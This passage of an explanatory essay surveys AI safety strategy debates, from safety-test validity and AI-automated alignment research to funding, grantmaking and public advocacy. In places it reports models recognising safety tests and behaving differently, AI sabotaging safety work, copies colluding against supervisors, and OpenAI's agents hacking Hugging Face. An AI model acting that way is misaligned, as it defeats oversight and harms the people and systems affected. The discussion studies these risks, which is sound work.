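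Theoretical research might also speed up AI, as Soares conceded about MIRI's work. Ngo thinks theory favours alignment much more than practical work does, but admits he has not yet explained why.

Marks raises a different problem, which is how to recognise progress. He argues that practical uses show which insights are real, and that Ngo trusts his own judgement of ideas too much. Ngo replies that asking only whether a method works teaches researchers very little, and that important theories can take decades to win recognition. He may be right, but if powerful AI is a few years away, funders can't wait decades to find out. A small, steady investment in theory makes sense in case alignment is very hard. Making theory the field's main priority would require more confidence that alignment is that hard, or that theory can deliver in time, than its results so far support.

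### Do safety tests measure safety?

Practical researchers can at least point to test scores, but a rising score doesn't always mean that models are safer. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of many models, combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. If more capable models almost always do better on a "safety" test, researchers could raise scores on it just by building more capable models.

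One of the study's co-authors recalls in a comment on Ngo's post that about half of the safety tests were highly correlated with general capability. The correlated tests included those of how well a model matches human preferences, which RLHF trains for. The study recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test should report this correlation.

A property can be important even if the correlation is high. A more capable model may give better medical advice, which will make patients safer. But commercial pressure will probably bring that improvement anyway, so funding it would be a poor use of scarce safety money. A test with a low correlation may still be useless, since it could measure something irrelevant.

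The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, and another commenter has asked for figures on models from 2025 and 2026. Later work has exposed a different weakness, which is that some models can now recognise a safety test. Such a model could do well on the test and still be unsafe in use, even if the results don't correlate with capability.

### Should AI do the alignment research?

There is now a larger version of the argument over RLHF, about having AI systems do much of the work of aligning their successors. Leike has argued for this for years, and Ngo reports that Anthropic, where Leike now works, pushed hard in this direction over the year to August 2026.

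In a comment on *What just happened?*, Marks sets out what the plan requires. Each generation of AI must not take over, must not sabotage the safety work people give it, and must be good enough at that work to help make the next generation meet the same conditions. Supporters think people only need to align an AI just capable enough to take on the research, and can then move up in small steps instead of aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly.

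The more handovers there are, the less likely it is that all of them go well. If there are ten independent handovers and each has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. Real handovers may not be independent, because an early model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to every later one.

Ngo's main objection is that making AI better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research. He thinks that if companies had automated alignment research a few years earlier, the AI doing it could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He also argues that developers have no reliable sign of how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails. Copies of the same model may also cooperate against their supervisors.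 Ngo compares the developers to the British rulers of India, a small group who kept control only while the people they ruled were divided.

Marks accepts that the reasons an AI doesn't take over will change as it becomes more capable. At first it can't, but later its safety will depend on its goals and the safeguards around it. He therefore thinks small improvements to the next generation are valuable, such as making it a little less inclined to sabotage safety work.

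Alignment work is also hard to check. Developers can measure capabilities by whether code runs or customers pay, but judging whether an argument about alignment is right often takes an expert, who may be wrong. Marks gives an example of a task that is hard to check: asking an AI to investigate an incident and write a broadly accurate report. His team at Anthropic works on supervising such tasks. Ngo replies that this work could remove the next big obstacle to capabilities and still not be good enough to oversee much more capable models.

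People who are fairly hopeful about alignment also disagree about this. *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives several reasons to think language models may be easier to align than earlier writers feared, but still opposes leaving AGI to align itself without supervision. Some independent researchers see an opportunity, because AI assistance could let them test unusual ideas without the support of a large institution.

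Whether automation helps depends on how much it speeds up alignment research compared with capabilities research. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs eight more years of work and dangerous AI is ten years away. If AI makes alignment research five times faster and capabilities research ten times faster, alignment will take about 19 months and dangerous AI will arrive in 12. Despite the faster progress, alignment work would finish about seven months after dangerous AI arrived instead of two years before.

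## How much depends on what funders choose to pay for?

Most independent alignment groups have nothing to sell, so they can seriously try a research agenda only if a donor pays for it. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor by a wide margin, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

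Most of this money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Other funders give much less. In February 2026 the British government's Alignment Project had about £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer.

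Julian Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people make all the world's AI safety grants. With that many grantmakers, $1 billion a year would average $17 million to $33 million each. AI companies also fund their own safety research, but outside those companies a few dozen people largely decide which ideas get tested.

### Big bets and quick approvals

Coefficient Giving has made grants easier to approve. A typical one now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

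The grants have also become much bigger. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field in 2024. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four years.

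The reasoning behind such bets is called *hits-based giving*. A fund accepts that many of its grants will fail, because a few successes could be worth more than all the failures cost. *Our grantmaking process*, a fund's account of how it chooses grants, compares this to venture capital. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna cites the research that led to the birth control pill as a bet that looked speculative at the time.

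Coefficient Giving's favourite example in AI safety is MATS, a training programme for researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project with five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have done so anyway, but even if the grant led only a modest share of them into the field, that would be a lot for $250,000.

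The comparison with venture capital fails when a grant does harm. An investor in a start-up can't lose more than the stake, but a donor who speeds up a dangerous technology can do damage worth far more than the grant. Suppose a fund makes ten grants of $1 million, nine achieve nothing and the tenth does $30 million worth of good, three times what the fund spent. If one of the nine had instead done $40 million worth of damage, the portfolio would have done more harm than good.

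### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

People still argue about whether Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made that mistake in 2017. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old, had approached it about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could use as it liked. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would also join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance.

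Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. If such AI came within 20 years, it thought, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Because nobody could plan well a decade ahead, a close relationship also seemed a better use of money than any single line of research.

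Open Philanthropy's forecast of OpenAI's importance was excellent, but its case for the grant dealt less well with possible harm. It noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, but didn't discuss whether $30 million would speed up that work. It judged only that general support was likely to be beneficial. It was also comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, which ended up far larger than expected because the other backers never paid most of what they had pledged.

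There were also personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure gave readers reason to be careful, but they still needed a judgement from someone without those ties.

In April 2017, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) questioned the price of the seat. One explanation raised in the discussion was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organisation could absorb it. Hoffman replied that he could believe this only if he disbelieved the published reasons, which rested on the partnership.

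Open Philanthropy did get access, but it didn't last. Karnofsky left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board in 2021. She was one of the directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. One commentator thinks the price was reasonable and the mistake was failing to protect the seat. It is doubtful that anyone could have protected it, since most of the staff had threatened to leave.

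How much the money sped up OpenAI depends on what would have happened without it. One person on the funder's side, who reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors a little sooner, and become a for-profit company sooner as a result.

A critic answered that research at the frontier is partly luck, and money buys more attempts. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. On those invented odds, $103 million gives a 64% chance of at least one breakthrough, and $133 million, roughly OpenAI's total donations with the grant, gives 74%. The person on the funder's side called this a bad analogy, because investors will back a laboratory that has a good story and smaller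 successes, and because OpenAI could have drawn on far more money that its first donors had pledged. The point about pledges is weak, since little of that money arrived. The point about investors is stronger, because OpenAI did attract them later, but nobody can show that it would have done so on the same terms without the grant.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2023, some months before OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad if all else is equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He pointed out that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he didn't regard it as one of Open Philanthropy's worse grants. A forum commenter recalls Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saying that the board seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe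 for legal reasons, which would mean that some of the evidence in the grant's favour isn't public.

In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna stresses how early the couple backed OpenAI, and the magazine reports that neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in it. This addresses suspicion about their motives, but not whether their support did harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review in depth, after three years, whether its involvement was making OpenAI a more positive force. In 2026 a critic was still calling for public reflection on what went wrong.

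Given what people knew in 2017, trying to gain influence over OpenAI was a reasonable bet for Open Philanthropy. But it should have publicly weighed how the money might speed up AI development before making what was its largest AI grant at the time.

### Money from AI companies

The wealth of AI companies is starting to pay for safety work, whereas in 2017 a safety donor was paying an AI company. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger puts that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

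The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic did in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, though many can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. OpenAI's staff waited 18 months before the company let them donate shares in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). OpenAI's foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, but the foundation's advisers urged it to base its grants on what communities say AI is doing to them, a far broader purpose than alignment.

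Much of the new money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But if Anthropic's founders spent 5% of their $112 billion each year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, AI safety would receive $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and Redwood's main backer depends on Anthropic for part of its future budget. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle, so they won't profit from it personally, but a higher share price still means more money to give away.

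A fall in AI share prices would cut funding for many safety groups at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose around 80% of their value within two years. That would shrink the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. One person who commented on his draft passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. Another suggested that money would matter less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Even so, a group that had just tripled its staff would have to dismiss people it might need again later.

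### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was struggling to hire enough people to give its money away. It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and perhaps more than $100 million. It also said that when it hired one fewer person, the money usually sat in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* makes a similar case and warns that much of the new money could take years to spend, but 80,000 Hours isn't an independent source, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

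When Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI governance, it warned that it might have to pause if it lacked the staff to evaluate them. It later closed the call, partly to free staff for creating new organisations. Hazell says that while he worked there, Open Philanthropy regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly good enough, or left them waiting, because nobody had time to assess them.

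The blogger Scott Alexander didn't see how this could be the whole explanation. He named five organisations, including MATS and the model-testing group METR, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He had also seen a cheaper way to make grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, takes on temporary evaluators who study applications for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would be one of them in 2026. He argued that either this approach works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it does more harm than good and SFF should stop.

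Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, now leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving. He gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money:

- The group may want more varied funders, and money from anyone else is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.
- More money would do some good there, but less than it would do elsewhere.
- The group has only recently become able to use more, and his staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
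- It is waiting in the queue.

Sometimes, he added, a large grant has already been approved but isn't widely known about yet. In other cases he knows something unfavourable about a group, and he wonders whether SFF's evaluators would make the same decision with more time and context. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for new organisations. That takes much longer than responding to applications, which as far as he knows is nearly all that SFF does.

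This last point answers Alexander's dilemma, because SFF's method can work for established groups while Coefficient Giving is short of people for a different and slower job. But not all of Muehlhauser's reasons point to a staff shortage. Hiring another grantmaker won't help a group that falls below the bar. Temporary evaluators might help groups that are waiting for evaluation or due for a reassessment, and he didn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't use some for that.

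Quick evaluation has drawbacks too. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), by someone who has advised SFF in three rounds, says the process was highly time constrained and that relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable. Nobody in the exchange compared the results of SFF's grants with those of Coefficient Giving's, which would have been the best evidence on whether the extra care is worthwhile.

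Staff may not be the only limit. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, accepted that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding. But when his team looked for the opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to fund. That helps to explain why Coefficient Giving now tries to create them. Its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. In the same post, Alexander says that billionaires already fund most of the obvious things, but that some political groups and candidates can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

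### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, ran out of money in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed the way funders make decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored every application against published criteria. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance.

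He found nothing comparable in AI safety. He looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five major funders and couldn't find one who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. He also counted about four people with a research background for every one with political advocacy experience. He thinks this is why AI governance has, on his estimate, three researchers for every advocate, and why good policy ideas have nobody to turn them into laws.

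The funders said no for several reasons. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it respected his group's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills, and that the group's lobbying record was better than expected but not strong enough. It also set a higher bar for groups that lobby, because US tax law treats gifts to them less favourably and fewer donors will fund them. It added that several other advocacy groups were by then doing great work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, liked the centre's work but had more promising projects than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the centre was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, but Green-Lowe denied this.

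Green-Lowe had just lost his funding, so he was not neutral, but the rejection letters he published support his complaint that applicants learn little about how funders judged them. The letters don't show that the funders judged him carelessly, because a funder can investigate an applicant at length and still send a short letter.

One funder objected that groups would chase whatever a scoring system counted, for example by holding pointless meetings in Congress. Green-Lowe answered that a fund could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the score whenever the result was silly. A bigger difficulty is choosing the weights. A homelessness agency can learn how many points a flat deserves by seeing what happens to the people who move in, but Green-Lowe himself says that AI governance offers almost no feedback of this kind. The weights in any scoring system would therefore begin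 as guesses and might stay that way. Writing them down would still let other people see and dispute them.

His complaint about experience is easier to act on. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Funders with similar backgrounds may also share blind spots. One SFF evaluator told Green-Lowe that he had mainly deferred to people in Washington, so rejections from five funders aren't necessarily five independent opinions.

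### Speed against care

Since then, Coefficient Giving has moved towards faster decisions with fewer sign-offs, not towards the formal scoring that Green-Lowe wanted. An invented example shows what that choice depends on. A fund has $100 million and measures the good it does in units. If it reviews every grant carefully, it has time to spend only $30 million this year, at 1.5 units per dollar. The other $70 million waits until next year, when it will do only 0.5 units per dollar because powerful AI will be closer, leaving less time for the work to have an effect. If the fund reviews quickly, it can spend the full $100 million this year. Those grants do 1 unit of good per dollar, except that some may do harm, at minus 3 units per dollar.

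| Policy | Calculation (millions) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 30 × 1.5 + 70 × 0.5 | 80 million units |
| Fast review, no harmful grants | 100 × 1 | 100 million |
| Fast review, a twentieth of the money does harm | 95 × 1 − 5 × 3 | 80 million |
| Fast review, a tenth of the money does harm | 90 × 1 − 10 × 3 | 60 million |
| Careful review with twice the staff | 60 × 1.5 + 40 × 0.5 | 110 million |

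Fast review does better than careful review only if less than a twentieth of the money does harm. Doubling the staff does better than either, which is the argument for hiring grantmakers. The comparison also depends on how much a delay reduces what each dollar achieves. If money spent next year produced 0.8 units per dollar instead of 0.5, careful review would produce 101 million units, slightly more than fast review even with no harmful grants.

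Coefficient Giving considers money today worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also wants the field to be ready if a wave of new donations arrives. Tuna regrets a delay in another cause. Her team identified lead poisoning as promising in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more data, and children suffered permanent harm in the meantime.

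The example assumes that careful review catches harmful grants, but the OpenAI grant suggests that it may not. Open Philanthropy visited the laboratory, talked to its leaders and consulted other AI groups and its own advisers before committing the money, yet it published no assessment of the most obvious danger. More weeks of the same investigation might not have helped, but assigning one person to argue against the grant might have.

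A fund can decide on some grants faster than others. If a training programme with a long record asks for another year's money, the worst likely result is waste, so the fund can approve it quickly. A grant that strengthens an AI company, or pays for a political campaign that could turn one party against AI safety, can do damage that no later grant will undo. For grants like these, it is worth waiting for a second and third opinion, preferably from people outside the first grantmaker's circle of friends.

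## Does it matter how organisations speak to the public and to governments?

An alignment organisation can't pass a law or order a company to stop training a model, so it has to persuade people who can. Organisations disagree about whether to do this through private meetings, joint statements by experts, or public demands that AI development stop.

### From private advice to calls for a halt

For years much of the field preferred to give advice privately. Supporters reason that a few people at AI companies and in governments make the important decisions and are more likely to listen to someone who hasn't attacked them in public. In 2023, for example, METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its responsible scaling policy, under which the company promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. But outsiders rarely learn what an adviser achieved, and an adviser who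 wants to be invited back has a reason to keep quiet when the company ignores the advice.

Few people in the field openly tried to slow AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the others' reasons for not trying. They argued that careful developers would fall behind reckless ones, that the whole world would have to coordinate, and that criticism would alienate friends inside the AI companies. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also largely avoided human cloning, even though they never explicitly agreed to. She thought it odd that people willing to try designing a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed persuading governments as too ambitious. Her examples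 show that restraint is possible, but few of those technologies had investors as rich or as committed as AI's.

Organisations publish expert statements so that concern about the danger will be seen as respectable. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Because it contained no particular policy proposal, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it also committed them to very little. A survey described in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

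Organisations that openly call for a stop are asking for much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. No leading company did so. In October 2025 the institute went further, calling for a conditional ban in its Statement on Superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

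MIRI changed its strategy more than most alignment organisations. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, the majority leader asked the guests, including MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought doomsday was.

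MIRI thought its new plan was very unlikely to work, but that every other plan was even less likely to. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, it wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

### Should the case for a halt rest on alignment being hard?

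Wei Dai, the critic of MIRI's earlier plan, supports a pause but worried about how MIRI argued for one. Yudkowsky had said that even 30 to 50 years of hard work wouldn't solve alignment, partly because existing institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. Dai pointed out that if this is true, policymakers can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right either.

He also feared that if alignment seemed to be going well for a few years, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen when it turned to other dangers. This could happen whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people couldn't see through, and everyone else who had called for a pause might lose credibility too.

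Dai put the chance of a disastrous future from failed alignment at about 50%. If alignment succeeded, he still saw about a 50% chance of disaster from other causes, such as people using enormous power before they were wise enough to, which brings the total to about 75% (50% plus half of the remaining 50%). On these figures, there would still be a strong case for slowing down even if alignment were completely solved, but a campaign that had talked only about alignment would have given up that argument.

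A MIRI employee replied that the organisation says what it believes, and that it should lose credibility if its predictions fail. He added that MIRI doesn't rely on the claim that alignment is generations away, and that officials can more easily check that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. He also thought some alternative messages were dangerous. A government told that bad people could use superintelligence to get their way may conclude that it could do the same, and start racing to build it.

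The reply defends MIRI's honesty well, but it doesn't address the damage to other people's credibility. Dai's scenario has also partly come true. Current models behave better than many people feared, and David Dalrymple's much lower estimate of extinction risk in January 2026 shows that informed people can change their minds substantially. An organisation that believes in several reasons for caution can honestly state them all. MIRI's worry about encouraging a race is grounds for choosing carefully which ones to state.

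### What insiders called mistakes

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them whether the movement had made any big mistakes. Some of their answers were about how the movement deals with outsiders.

| Alleged mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
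| Pushing extreme or weird views | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and policy for too long | 3 |

The complaints about extremism and the pause suggest that the movement should be more moderate and get along with powerful institutions, while the complaints about AI companies suggest that it should be more independent and confrontational. Six interviewees wanted better communication but didn't agree on what that meant. Evan Hubinger criticised the company Conjecture for attacking sensible policies, such as responsible scaling, for not going far enough. David Krueger thought the movement was too afraid to say bluntly that AI might take over.

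A group could act on both sets of complaints by keeping its distance from AI companies and working more with academics and people who study AI's present harms, as some of McLean's interviewees wanted. The choice is harder for someone a company already trusts, because public criticism could end that trust. Daniel Filan compared this with environmentalism, whose supporters mostly protest against oil companies from outside, and found it hard to tell which approach works better.

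The numbers are too small to settle anything. Three people thought calling for a pause was bad and one was in favour, but the others may have had views they didn't mention. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The interviews do show that experienced people in the same field saw opposite faults in its public strategy.

### What experiments find about messages

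Experiments can test some of these disagreements. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read nothing.

The existential-risk headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They found no consistent sign that the headlines made people care less about immediate harms such as bias and job losses, which worried people more than catastrophe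 did throughout. This is fairly good evidence against the common charge that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems.

A small change in belief may not lead anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time, chosen at random from 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should build pressure for regulation by appealing to everyday concerns.

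But their method only ranks messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all of them work. It also measures which messages people find compelling, and nobody checked whether those people later signed anything. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw jobs as a reason for political action.

Making the threat to jobs seem closer doesn't worry people much more either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomised survey from March 2024 in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one.

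Another concern is honesty. A commenter on McLean's findings worried that groups trying to sound normal were emphasising dangers they didn't consider the most likely, and that this led to poor policies. A law that protects children from chatbots may be good, but it won't necessarily restrain a company building superintelligence.

Citing a real event may help with this problem. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of tests of an argument for worrying about catastrophic risk. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced them with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Engagious calls its persuasive effect sizable. The full story of the hack came out between the rounds, though, and may have changed opinions by itself.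 Still, the result fits an observation by Trippenbach and colleagues that the campaign against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and to bombed cities that many people remembered.

Speaking to people in person might have a larger effect than a headline, but the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on MIRI's book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

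The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* applies a similar before-and-after test to media items. People in such studies can often guess which answer the researchers hope for.

None of these studies shows that the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, and Kestin and Soares surveyed people at the event. But in research on other subjects, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) still found an effect a month after people read a single opinion article. A campaign would need its effect to last until an election or a vote, while opponents were also advertising.

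The public may not need much persuading about policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters polled in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which is close to MIRI's fallback demand. The institute campaigns for regulation and made people choose between two options, so the figure probably overstates how firmly they hold this view. The poll also doesn't measure how much they care about the issue. In a 2025 survey of five countries used by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

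### Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

A group that demands a halt might make a group that wants safety tests look reasonable, or make the whole movement look mad. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect* and have studied it mostly in the climate and animal-rights movements.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one group, whose aims and tactics varied at random, and then about a moderate group that was always the same. When the first group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal-rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a longer scale. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation.

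Radical aims didn't have this effect, so the best-known calls to halt AI, which combine a far-reaching demand with peaceful methods, may do little to make moderate groups look better. The groups making these calls could also lose a lot of support. In the animal-rights experiment, support for a group was 4.46 when it wanted to improve farms, but 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals. The loss may be smaller for AI groups, since most people eat meat but few are attached to superintelligence.

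Other experiments disagree about whether moderates gain at all.

- **France.** *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* covers a preregistered experiment with 8,001 people. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, for joining the movement and for climate policies, and a moderate group got no benefit.
- **Austria.** In a preregistered experiment with 1,407 adults, described in *They’re going too far*, a radical group helped a moderate one only if the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it.

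There is also some evidence from a real protest. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to fossil fuels, blocked the M25 motorway for a week in November 2022 (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% in about two weeks, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A UN climate summit took place at the same time, which may explain part of the rise. Greater awareness of the protests was not associated with more support for climate policies, and there were weak signs that already sceptical people became more sceptical.

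Extreme protest can also damage a group while drawing attention to its cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protest reduced support for the protesters but raised concern about climate change. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 review found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals are violent.

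In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and other protesters have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's. Going by the climate studies, peaceful demands for a ban on AI probably do little harm to moderate AI groups, but these groups should quickly and publicly reject violence. This advice is tentative because the public already knew the climate movement well and could tell its groups apart. Many people have never heard of any AI safety group, so they may judge them all by the first one they see.

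### What did advocates achieve in California?

Changing opinions is only useful if it changes what companies and governments do. California is an unusually well-documented test case, because advocates there failed to get a bill enacted in 2024 and then succeeded with a weaker one in 2025.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The sponsors helped shape the bill. Supporters collected endorsements from Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI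 companies.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

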